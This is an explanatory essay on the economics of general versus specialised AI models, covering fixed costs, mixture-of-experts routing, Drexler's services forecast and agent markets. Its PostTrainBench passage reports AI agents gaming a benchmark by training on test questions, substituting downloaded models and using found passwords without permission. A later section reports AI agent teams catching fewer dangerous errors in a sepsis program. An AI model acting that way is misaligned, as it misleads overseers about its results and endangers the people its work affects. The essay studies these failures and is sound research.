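One of the researchers' examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a machine that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. At their discount rate, those savings are worth roughly $65,000 over five years, while the engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million. The bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

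Svanberg and colleagues also considered a "bare-bones" version in which data and computing were free and a small team built the system for $165,000, plus $122,840 a year. Even then, the bakery would need about 55 bakers for the system to be worth its cost. The table shows what share of American businesses' pay for vision tasks goes to tasks that would be worth automating.

| Arrangement | Share of pay |
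|---|---|
| Each company builds its own system | 23% |
| Each company builds a bare-bones system | 49% |
| One system per task serves the whole country | 88% |

Sharing systems between companies made a larger difference than cutting costs. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work on its own. The researchers doubted that outside suppliers would soon reach 88%, because finding and persuading thousands of customers is expensive, and a system that spots broken bones in X-rays might not work on ultrasound scans.

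The researchers also thought it unlikely that general models would completely displace specialised ones. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts. This reason is weaker now, because a company can give a general model pictures from its catalogue along with the customer's photograph. Someone still has to collect the pictures, though, and the model has to process all of them on every use, which raises *g*. The researchers' other reason was that progress in general models might slow down, which has not happened so far.

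*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, considers companies that can automate part of a task. It points out that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often a fairly good model with people handling the cases it gets wrong. It estimates that about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating when each company builds its own system. The two studies model the decision to automate differently, so the drop from the earlier study's 23% does not mean that automation has become less attractive.

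### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used an example to explain why general models change these economics. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to build a machine for each task, such as translating, driving or stacking boxes. Companies would automate the most profitable task first, then slowly move on to less profitable ones. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion to build, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

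The first task costs $1 trillion whether a company builds a separate machine or a general model. The second costs another $1 trillion with a separate machine, but $1 billion if the general model is adapted to it. For 1,000 tasks, separate machines would cost $1,000 trillion, while the general model and all its adaptations would cost about $2 trillion. Barnett concluded that AI could go quickly from automating almost nothing to almost everything, though he acknowledged that the speed was debatable, since generality increases by degrees. He also expected that only a few companies could afford to build the general model.

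Barnett argued that developers will still fine-tune the general model for each task and then compress it as far as they can without making it unacceptably worse, because a large general model costs more to run. How much they can compress it depends on the task. A chief executive's job may need all of the model's abilities, while translation may need very few.

General models therefore compete with specialised ones for customers, but they also make specialised models much cheaper to build, as Gemma did for Airbnb. A specialised model built this way has a much smaller fixed cost, *F*, but still needs enough uses to repay it.

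### The case for many small models

Some researchers think companies should already be using small models for most of their work. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at NVIDIA, observes that most AI agents send every request to one large general model, although many of the requests are fairly simple. An agent that books travel, for example, spends much of its time filling in forms and choosing between a few software tools. The paper recommends small models for such steps and outlines a procedure for converting existing agents. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for difficult reasoning, long documents and safety-critical decisions.

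NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI chips, has a commercial interest in the argument because companies that run their own models have to buy or rent chips, although large models also need its chips. A company can easily check the argument against its own records by counting how often each kind of request comes up and testing whether a small model handles it. The argument applies best to steps that an agent repeats constantly, since the savings on those can repay the cost of fine-tuning.

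*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that running AI models now uses more energy than training them, and that lengthy reasoning greatly increases the energy used. It also argues that large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people had already worked out precise rules and concepts. The paper proposes supplying similar rules and concepts for other fields and using them to train small models, typically with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

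One form of structure is a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by labelled links. A medical graph might record that drug A blocks a certain enzyme and that this enzyme breaks down drug B. A program can follow the two links to generate both a question (what happens to the level of drug B when a patient takes both drugs?) and its answer (it rises). The small model can therefore train on large numbers of such questions without learning a larger model's mistakes. Belova and colleagues envisage many of these specialists working together, with another small model sending each question to the right ones.

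Their method lowers *s* but may raise *F* considerably. Experts have to build the graph and keep it up to date, the kind of work that made expert systems expensive to maintain. AI can now do some of it, but someone still has to check the results. A large collection of specialists also brings back the problem of idle machines. If each of 1,000 small models needs its own processor and gets one request a minute, a general model will be cheaper. Operators can avoid some of this idle time by loading one shared model and swapping in a small set of extra parameters for each task. The researchers also want specialists to run on people's phones, which would avoid the need to rent processors.

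### AI agents that train other models

Most of *F* usually pays for people to choose the data, write the training program, look for faults and try again. If an AI agent can do this work, *F* could fall a great deal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could do it. Each agent had ten hours with one graphics processor to improve a small language model on a given benchmark. The agent could search the web and use any training method, but it could not train on the test questions or substitute another model. There were 28 assignments, one for each pairing of four small models with seven benchmarks.

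Claude Opus 4.5 trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write short programs. The first run, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time when it was 38% complete. Claude tried again with 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and then trained on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The work took 9 hours and 20 minutes and used $4.62 worth of tokens, plus about $28 for the processor at $3 an hour.

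Later agents have done much better on the benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for newer models and for its own system. In that system, several agents search a library of more than 300 research papers for training methods and change one part of the process at a time. The table gives average scores, as percentages, for the four small models. "Official versions" are the same models after their developers trained them for general use.

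| Trained by | All seven benchmarks | Using software functions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting models) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 94.4 | 26.4 |
| TrainExplorer, running GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 34.7 |
| Their developers (official versions) | 51.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 |

The agents beat the developers at teaching a model to call software functions, which means choosing a function and filling in its inputs exactly. A company might want a small model for this kind of narrow, checkable skill. The developers' official training took far more computation, but it had to cover conversation, safety and much else, while the agents could concentrate on one benchmark. The agents remained far behind in creative writing, where success is harder to define.

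Part of the overall improvement came from learning how to format answers. Rank and colleagues found that showing the starting models a few examples with each question raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. The examples barely helped with function calling, where the models still scored below 2%, so training made a real difference there.

Agents improve with better tools as well as with better models. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, preparing data, training and testing into instructions and software that an agent can use. In the scores published in *TrainExplorer*, these raised GPT-5.4's average from 19.0% to 26.9%.

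Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using passwords they had found to generate data without permission. If a company's agent trained on the test, the resulting model would look excellent but fail in use. A company using an agent therefore has to keep some examples where the agent cannot reach them, and have people label those examples reliably.

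This checking may become the largest part of *F*. If the agent and the processor cost $33, and staff prepare 1,000 test examples at $2 each, the total is $2,033. With a saving of 0.9 cents per use, the company breaks even at about 226,000 uses instead of 10 million. Many tasks in the long tail would reach that number, but a task that comes up a few hundred times a year would not.

### Specialised chips and falling prices

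Chip buyers have faced the same choice for much longer. A universal processor can run any program, while a specialised one does fewer things much faster or with less power. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the fixed cost of producing a specialised chip with the most advanced technology at about $80 million in 2018. The maker has to recover this from however many chips it sells.

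Their analysis also accounts for continuing improvement in the general option, which the simple break-even rule leaves out. A customer who buys universal processors can replace them with better ones every few years, while the specialised chip stays as it was. They calculated how many specialised chips a maker must produce for specialising to be worthwhile.

| Specialised chip's initial speed advantage | If universal chips improve 48% a year | If universal chips improve 8% a year |
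|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

In their best years, universal chips improved by about 48% a year, fast enough to make up a twofold disadvantage against specialised chips in under two years. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by only about 8% a year, and at that rate catching up takes nine years, so specialised chips became worthwhile for many more uses.

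Customers also have to adapt their software. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, Thompson and Spanuth put this cost at $11 per line of code. Once a company has paid it, moving back to universal chips becomes less attractive.

Sales of universal chips had paid for the research that improved them. Thompson and Spanuth feared that if large customers switched to specialised chips, there would be less money for improving universal ones, which would give more customers reason to switch. Customers whose programs could not use specialised chips, or who were too few to pay for designing one, would be left with universal chips that hardly improved.

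General AI models are now in the opposite position, because the price of a given level of performance is falling much faster than computing prices ever did. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They based the estimate on the cheapest model to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered graduate-level science questions for an average of 30 cents each in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

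Everyday tasks have become cheaper too. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) describes asking models to research his interests and build him a personal news page. This cost about $1 with the previous generation of models. GPT-5.6 Luna did it for about 10 cents with decent results, and he did not have to train anything.

A specialised model that starts out ten times cheaper to run can therefore lose its advantage quickly. If its running cost stays the same and the general model's falls 13-fold a year, the two will cost the same to run after about 11 months. The saving per use shrinks meanwhile, so a company that spent $90,000 on the specialised model would need about 31 million uses to recover its money, three times as many as if prices had stayed steady.

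The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 66% a quarter, and slows to about 32% a quarter after two years. At the slower rate, the specialised model in this example would keep its advantage for about 18 months. It would still need 31 million uses but would have longer to reach them. Companies therefore take the greatest risk when they build a specialised model to copy something that general models have only just learned to do.

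These estimates probably overstate what most buyers gain. Developers may train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and few companies switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. A company with a specialised model can also fine-tune a newer small model on its existing data. If an agent can do that for $33, the company can afford to repeat it several times a year.

Specialised models become cheaper to run as chips improve, even without retraining. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, almost exactly the rate at which universal processors improved in their best years. Most of these chips are graphics processors, which Thompson and Spanuth treated as specialised but which now run nearly every kind of AI model. A company that designs a chip for only one kind of model has to compete with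 them, and by Thompson and Spanuth's reasoning it needs either an enormous speed advantage or a very large market.

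## Building a general service out of specialised parts

If specialised models are cheap enough, a company could in principle collect hundreds of them and offer customers everything a general model does. It would then need a way to pass each request to the right specialist and combine the answers. Developers do this inside a single model, with separate models behind a router, or with a general model that calls narrow programs as tools.

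One question can show how each arrangement works. A doctor asks whether a patient with diabetes and failing kidneys should keep taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so it can build up to dangerous levels when they fail. A good answer draws on knowledge of diabetes, kidney disease and drug safety.

### Experts inside one model

Many of the largest language models use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

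*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. Most of the weights are zero, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the model saves computation because it need not run the experts with zero weight. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer that uses two of its 64 experts for each token. If the router's two highest scores are 2 and 1, a standard formula can turn them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

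The model splits the doctor's question into a few dozen tokens, and the router in each layer chooses experts for each token separately instead of sending the whole question to one expert. "Metformin" and "kidneys" may go to different experts in one layer and to the same expert in the next. A bad choice makes the answer a little worse, and neither the doctor nor the developer can easily tell which choice was responsible.

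In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of the sub-networks called "experts" from the passages where each had the most effect. They concluded that experts mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than handling a subject such as medicine or law, which is what the name suggests. An expert can therefore work almost entirely on mathematical text and contribute nothing to solving the problems in it.

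Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models. For each kind of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese, they picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. So the models have something like medical neurons, but these are spread over experts that also handle other subjects.

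Neurons specific to a given subject are not spread evenly across the experts. On average, between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their share of these neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of them. The routers also sent these experts more text from that subject than from others. This may explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since an expert can lean towards medicine without specialising in it.

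Models differ in how far their experts specialise by subject. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores this from 0, where every subject uses the same experts in the same proportions, to 1, where no two subjects share any experts. Models in the Qwen3 family scored between 0.37 and 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 between 0.22 and 0.40. Specialisation by language also varies. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

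A developer therefore can't extract the kidney expert and sell it separately, or replace it when medical guidelines change. Experts are not obviously the best unit to remove even when the aim is only to shrink a model. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons from one model, choosing them one by one across all the experts, it scored 2.9 points higher on average than with a method that removed whole experts. The parts are specialised, roughly as in Tooby's bundle of savants, but training divided the work among them in a way that doesn't match academic subjects.

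### Routers and tools

A router between models picks a model for a whole question or a large part of it, perhaps by subject, difficulty or price. Belova and colleagues cite a system called MasRouter, which improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% and reduced computation by sending work to models of a suitable size.

The doctor's question is hard to route because it spans several fields. A router that classifies it as a diabetes question may send it to a model that can give the usual dose of metformin but contains little information about kidneys. That model could give a fluent answer that is correct for most patients but dangerous for this one.

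Even on questions that fit one field, the router's mistakes can cancel out the specialists' advantage. Suppose each specialist gets 90% of questions right in its own field and 50% outside it. If the router picks the right field 95% of the time, the service gets 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88% right. A general model that gets 89% right in every field would beat the service, even though each specialist would score higher in its own field.

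The third arrangement leaves a general model in charge. Given the doctor's question, the model could run a calculator that estimates kidney function from a blood test, look up the limits for metformin in a database, and then write the answer. Belova and colleagues recommend the same approach for other calculations, such as calling AlphaFold for a protein's structure or a statistical forecasting program for a price forecast.

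The general model can fail here by not calling the calculator or by giving it the wrong input. Laboratories report creatinine, the substance the blood test measures, in two units that differ by a factor of about 88. A simple calculator will accept a number in the wrong unit and return a very wrong estimate. Like MYCIN at the limits of its knowledge, it gives no warning. The general model needs some medical knowledge of its own to detect that the result makes no sense.

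Tool use lets specialised systems survive without direct customers. The many specific tools that Hanson considered so valuable still exist, but a general model controls when they are used.

### Drexler's forecast of AI services

In his January 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that general ability would arrive as a growing set of services, rather than as the single do-everything agent that most writers on advanced AI had imagined. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the report, a service is an AI system that does a particular task within fixed limits on its time, resources and output. Translation counts as a service even if it is superhuman and requires detailed knowledge of history and engineering.

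Drexler argued that a collection of specialised services could eventually do anything, because creating a service is also a task. When no existing service could do a task, a service for making services could train a new system or combine existing ones. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. He expected AI research to speed up in the same way, as services that design AI improved the components of later services, without any program having to rewrite itself.

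Drexler thought that combining all these abilities in one agent would bring little benefit, much as people do better by dividing up their work. He also thought specialised services would be safer. Strong pressure to do one task well tends to remove other abilities, just as a racing car optimised for speed can't also carry fifty passengers. Because services exchange information through defined channels, people can see what each one has received, even if they can't see how it works inside.

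The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler several times and was not persuaded. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepted that services would probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. He summed up his doubts about what would happen after that as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitor to a unified agent.

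Part of his case was that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression drew on conversations, reading and a lot of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how an understanding service would pass it to an essay-writing service. He added that a mind might well have parts, but that a system whose parts people had to specify, or even understand, would be much worse than one that learned its own.

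He also pointed out that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in one system, is more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Finally, something has to combine the services for each new task. That overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would look a lot like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

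Shah had a similar objection. In vision and language, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that people assembled from parts, and he expected a unified agent to outperform services at most tasks in the same way. He thought services would still come first, because structured systems are usually available sooner and need less computation. In the comments on his summary, Wei Dai asked why people wouldn't build an agent out of services as soon as the services existed. Shah replied that Drexler would see little point in it, since the services could already do whatever the agent could.

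OpenAI published GPT-2 the month after Drexler's report. Four years later, when GPT-4 was available, Drexler reviewed his forecast and judged that its general picture still fitted well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined that specialised services would run on specialised systems, but a single model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He now concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can give a broad model a narrow role by training it further or just by instructing it.

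Drexler also conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a single system with so many abilities would be too complicated to build. He now thought that broad agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer them to a well-organised set of task-focused agents, and he expected the best general applications to combine several models.

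Drexler was right about much of how people now use AI. Companies pay for AI to do bounded tasks, general models call narrower programs, and the agents in *PostTrainBench* improved other models without altering themselves. But he wrongly expected broad ability to build up one service at a time. It came mostly from training single networks on enormous amounts of text, much as Ngo's point about shared faculties would suggest. Ngo was less accurate about the training method. He leaned towards agents that learned by acting freely in simulated worlds, whereas the first broad models learned mainly by predicting text.

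### Societies of domain models

Belova and colleagues have revived Drexler's idea with small language models as the parts. Each model would have superhuman ability in one field, which they call domain-specific superintelligence, and many such models would form a "society". They see no need for one model with every ability if such a society can outperform experts in each field.

One of their examples is a clinical question about diabetic kidney disease, so the doctor's question about metformin can follow the same route. A front-end model first identifies the doctor's question and requests any missing information, such as recent test results. It then divides the question among specialist systems for diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease, drugs and clinical guidelines. The kidney system must assess how well the kidneys work before the drug system can assess the dose. The systems can also send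 each other queries as they work. A last stage compares their conclusions, resolves conflicts, and checks the result against guidelines and rules about when a drug is unsafe. If the uncertainty is too great, it refers the question to a person.

This design is easier to update and investigate than a mixture of experts inside one model. When the guidelines on kidney disease change, a developer can replace the kidney specialist without changing the rest. If the advice is wrong, investigators can find out whether the front end left out the kidney question, the specialist answered it wrongly or the final check missed the error.

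Errors accumulate when specialists are combined. If an answer depends on five specialists, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. The final check would have to catch most of these errors. Belova and colleagues recognise that specialists who simply exchange messages may misunderstand each other, repeat work or start from inconsistent assumptions. They want the checks to rely on rules and outside tools wherever possible.

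Their evidence is stronger for individual specialised models than for a service that combines them. They describe a medical model with 14 billion parameters that learned from chains of one to three linked facts and then answered questions requiring four or five links. On the hardest questions it did much better than the general models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The specialist had an advantage because its training and the test both used chains of linked facts, and doctors' questions do not always have that form. The result is also little evidence of how well a dozen such models would work together.

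### Coordination costs and the division of labour

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy studied the human version of this problem in 1992. The traditional view, which goes back to Adam Smith, was that the size of the market limits specialisation, since a village cannot keep a heart surgeon busy. Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often what limits it. Workers who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them, but they also have to pass work to each other, explain it and deal with misunderstandings. The best number of specialists, *n*, is the one that maximises

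output per worker = *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*)

where *B* is what each worker produces before coordination costs and *C* is each worker's share of those costs. Suppose *B* is 10√*n* and *C* is *n*. Output per worker is then 24 with 16 specialists, 25 with 25, and 24 again with 36, so the best team has 25 members. If coordination becomes half as expensive, the best team grows to 100.

AI agents can exchange long messages in seconds, which should lower *C* and favour more specialists. But AI may also reduce *B*. People benefit from specialising largely because learning takes years and each person has to do it separately, whereas a developer can train a network once and copy it. If the benefit in the example also halves, the best team goes back to 25. The effect of AI on specialisation therefore depends on whether *B* or *C* falls faster.

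### Whether AI systems would need to trade

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, argues for an extreme version of the second possibility. It argues that human beings need markets, contracts and prices because they cannot share the contents of their minds. They learn slowly, pass on knowledge imperfectly and cannot practise law and medicine at the same moment. A machine that has mastered contract law could send the relevant weights to another machine, like a file. The essay predicts that such machines will merge into something like a single mind, with no more need for internal trade than the two halves of a brain.

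The essay responded to Seb Krier, who had written that people overrate individual intelligence, and that most innovation comes from cooperation and competition. He had also pointed out that the cost of running a model is finite, as is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Citing Sutton's bitter lesson, the essay argues that specialised systems keep appearing but the next general model overtakes them, and that the same few models are now the best at nearly everything, with minor exceptions such as Go. Chess and weather forecasting show that the exceptions are less minor than this suggests, but the description fits most work with text.

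Several commenters argued that even a model that is excellent at everything can't do everything at once, because each job needs its own context. The model needs the company's documents, its customers' preferences and the history of the project, and supplying these temporarily turns a general model into a specialist. One copy can pass its notes to another, but eventually the second copy's context window fills up. If future models learn on the job by changing their weights, copies with different experience may become incompatible, and a skill that one has learned may not work in another.

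The essay's author replied that most jobs involve little context. People usually become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general professional skill, which the model would already have. The rest could be summarised. A commenter who agreed with much of this expected one design to be able to learn any job quickly, but did not expect one model to hold the knowledge for every job at once, because new contexts would appear at least as fast as models could absorb them.

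Sending "the relevant weights" is also much harder than sending a file. A developer can copy a whole model perfectly, but measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the part responsible for one subject has no clear boundary. Another commenter compared the idea to reusing a software library, which anyone can copy but which takes a lot of work to integrate safely into another program.

Running costs are a separate reason for specialists. Even if copying were perfect, a model with every skill would still cost more per use than a small one, and nobody would use it to check millions of holiday listings. The essay is persuasive about specialists that exist because learning is slow, but much weaker about those that exist because computation costs money or because each job has its own facts. Specialists that exist because jobs have different facts can share a single trained model, so a world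 full of them might contain very few separately trained models.

### An internal market for agents

*Economy of Minds*, a June 2026 paper, describes a small experiment on specialists of that second kind. All the agents in a given test run on the same language model, which the researchers never retrain. Each agent consists of a fixed bid, some money and two sets of written instructions, one for deciding when to offer its services and one for doing the work.

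At each step of a task, the agents that rate themselves as useful enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward the task brings. An agent therefore makes money by leaving the work in a state that the next agent will pay for. Every agent pays rent between tasks, and the software removes those that go bankrupt. It creates new agents by making small changes to the instructions of rich agents and correcting the instructions of failed ones. The software sets a new agent's bid just above its rivals' at the first auction it enters, so it gets at least one chance to act.

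The financial research experiment had 30 training tasks and 20 test tasks. Each specialist had one of four tools. After training, the market solved 12 of the test tasks (60%), only three more than a single agent that had all four tools (45%).

When the researchers added the agent with all four tools to the market, its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then dwindled until only one such agent was left. Meanwhile, the number of agents that searched company filings and the number that searched the web each rose to between five and eight.

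The specialists' advantage came from their instructions rather than from greater knowledge of finance, since every agent used the same underlying model. The instructions for searching filings came to specify the exact company, type of document and financial year. The generalist's instructions gained broader advice, such as dividing up the question, covering every year and checking that the numbers looked sensible. The researchers blame the limited room for instructions, but even the final version is under 200 words long, and current models can follow far more than that. A generalist that could load the specialists' instructions when needed might have done as well as any of them. The result therefore seems to reflect how the software rewrote the instructions more than any deep limit on general systems. The auction rules may also have contributed, because they favour whichever kind of agent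 has the most new offspring.

The paper's other tests also count against a general advantage for specialists. In mathematics, the market's reported score of 57.0% with the Llama model comes from its best run. Its average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% the same model scored working alone without restrictions. In scientific research, the agent that did the reasoning gradually learned to do the verifier's checks itself. An early success took ten steps and all five roles, while a later one took three steps and the verifiers did not bid. Some difficult tasks still needed the longer sequence, but the market divided the work less when one agent could do the whole job.

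### Teams that check less

Dividing work among copies of the same model can also make the result less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in each comparison ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the project into eight parts, one for each programmer.

In one project, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between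 saving lives and staying within the budget.

The teams' programs missed more cases. In the second project, a news recommender, the agents had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. The table shows how far each team's average safety score fell below that of a single agent running on the same model.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
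|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't assume that more capable models will work together more safely, or test one agent to predict how a team will behave.

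Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' records of their work on the sepsis project. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous mistakes, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. The same behaviour appeared in the news project but explained less of the gap.

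Each AI programmer had more or less followed its instructions to finish one part. Staying within an assignment is usually a virtue in an AI agent, but here it meant that none of them looked after the whole. Adding a group chat did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, and did nearly as well on the news project for every model except Opus 4.6. The experiments covered only Claude models, and all the agents in a team had the same abilities. The programmer's role would be harder to fill among true specialists, because whoever took it would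 have to understand every part well enough to see when the combination was dangerous.

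## What competition, wages and the law reward

Companies build whichever kind of AI, general or specialised, earns them the most profit. That depends on quality and cost, but also on what their rivals sell and what the law lets them offer. Their choices affect workers' pay, and workers would sometimes be better off with a different kind of machine.

### How specialising protects a seller

When two companies sell equally good products, customers buy the cheaper one, so the companies undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. A company can avoid this by offering something its rivals cannot quickly copy. Suppose two general models can each review a contract for 10 cents in running costs, and competition has pushed the price down to about 10 cents. A third company has trained a system on thousands of its own past contracts, and each of its reviews saves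 a lawyer 60 cents' worth more checking than the general models do. As long as its rivals lack those contracts, it can charge almost 70 cents and still win the customer. Its customers' corrections also help it improve the product, which makes it harder for rivals to match.

Sutskever expected powerful AI to follow this pattern. "Competition loves specialization," he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, adding that the same is true of evolution. He imagined several companies with systems that learn as well as people do, where one company is much better at some complicated area of business and another is really good at litigation. He said even a superintelligent system could be both narrow and useful.

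Patel objected that a system able to learn like a person could learn litigation too. Sutskever replied that the leading company in a field would have used a huge amount of computing and experience to reach that position, and others would not want to repeat the effort. Patel then asked why the first company with such a learner would not set one copy to learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument", but had a strong intuition that it would not happen.

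Patel had the stronger argument. A head start explains why a follower might avoid the leader's field, but not why a leader that can copy its system cheaply would leave any field to others. Sutskever's forecast is more plausible where learning a field requires something that computing power cannot provide, such as a hospital's records or a law firm's case files. He also said that pretrained models are all much alike because developers train them on the same data, which makes private data one of the better ways to stand out.

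### Why large laboratories sell general models

A general model lets its developer sell one product to lawyers, programmers and doctors. Suppose keeping a model among the best costs $20 billion a year, and the customers in each of ten fields would together pay $5 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. A laboratory that sold to only one field could not cover the $20 billion even with no competitors, but one that sold to all ten could collect $50 billion.

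The same arithmetic limits the number of laboratories. If *M* is the total amount customers pay each year above running costs, and *F* is each laboratory's yearly fixed cost, then:

number of laboratories that can survive ≤ *M*/*F*

In the example, *M*/*F* is 2.5, so there is room for two laboratories. But competing laboratories cut their prices, which reduces *M*, so there may be room for only one. High fixed costs therefore favour both generality and concentration.

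Breadth can also make a product more useful to people who already own related ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe how Google and Apple combine devices, operating systems and applications, and how the Microsoft 365 package helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant. An assistant that can already open a customer's email and documents has an advantage over a slightly better specialised one that cannot.

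El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this risky for buyers. In 2023 foreign attackers broke into Microsoft's cloud services and compromised several American institutions. The paper argues that the breach may also have endangered customers who used only a few of the services, because the services were so closely connected. It also compares "everything" products to the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where one employer owned the housing and shops and often ran the schools, and blames the towns' failure partly on trying to do everything. This comparison is weaker, since an employer had to hire teachers for each new school, whereas a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost.

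Selling to everyone does not guarantee a profit. Sutskever pointed out that whenever one company made an advance, others produced something similar and pushed prices down. He thought that even if technical progress stalled, the laboratories could have "stupendous revenue" but perhaps not profits, because they would have to work hard to differentiate themselves. A large laboratory therefore has some of the same reasons to specialise as a small company. It can do this by letting other companies adapt its model for their own customers.

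### Who builds and who rents

Many makers of specialised products now rent or adapt a general model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) attributes this to the cost of training. Hospitals and law firms have confidential data that general models lack, but few could afford to train a large model of their own (GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more). They can instead upload their data to a laboratory's computers and pay one fee for fine-tuning and another for each use, while the laboratory keeps the model.

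Qian and colleagues' main examples are Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to make legal assistants. Lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for one such assistant, CoCounsel. These examples come from 2024. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) includes newer ones. The programming tool Cursor combines models from several developers with its own instructions and software, and the office software company Notion built a feature for AI agents on Claude.

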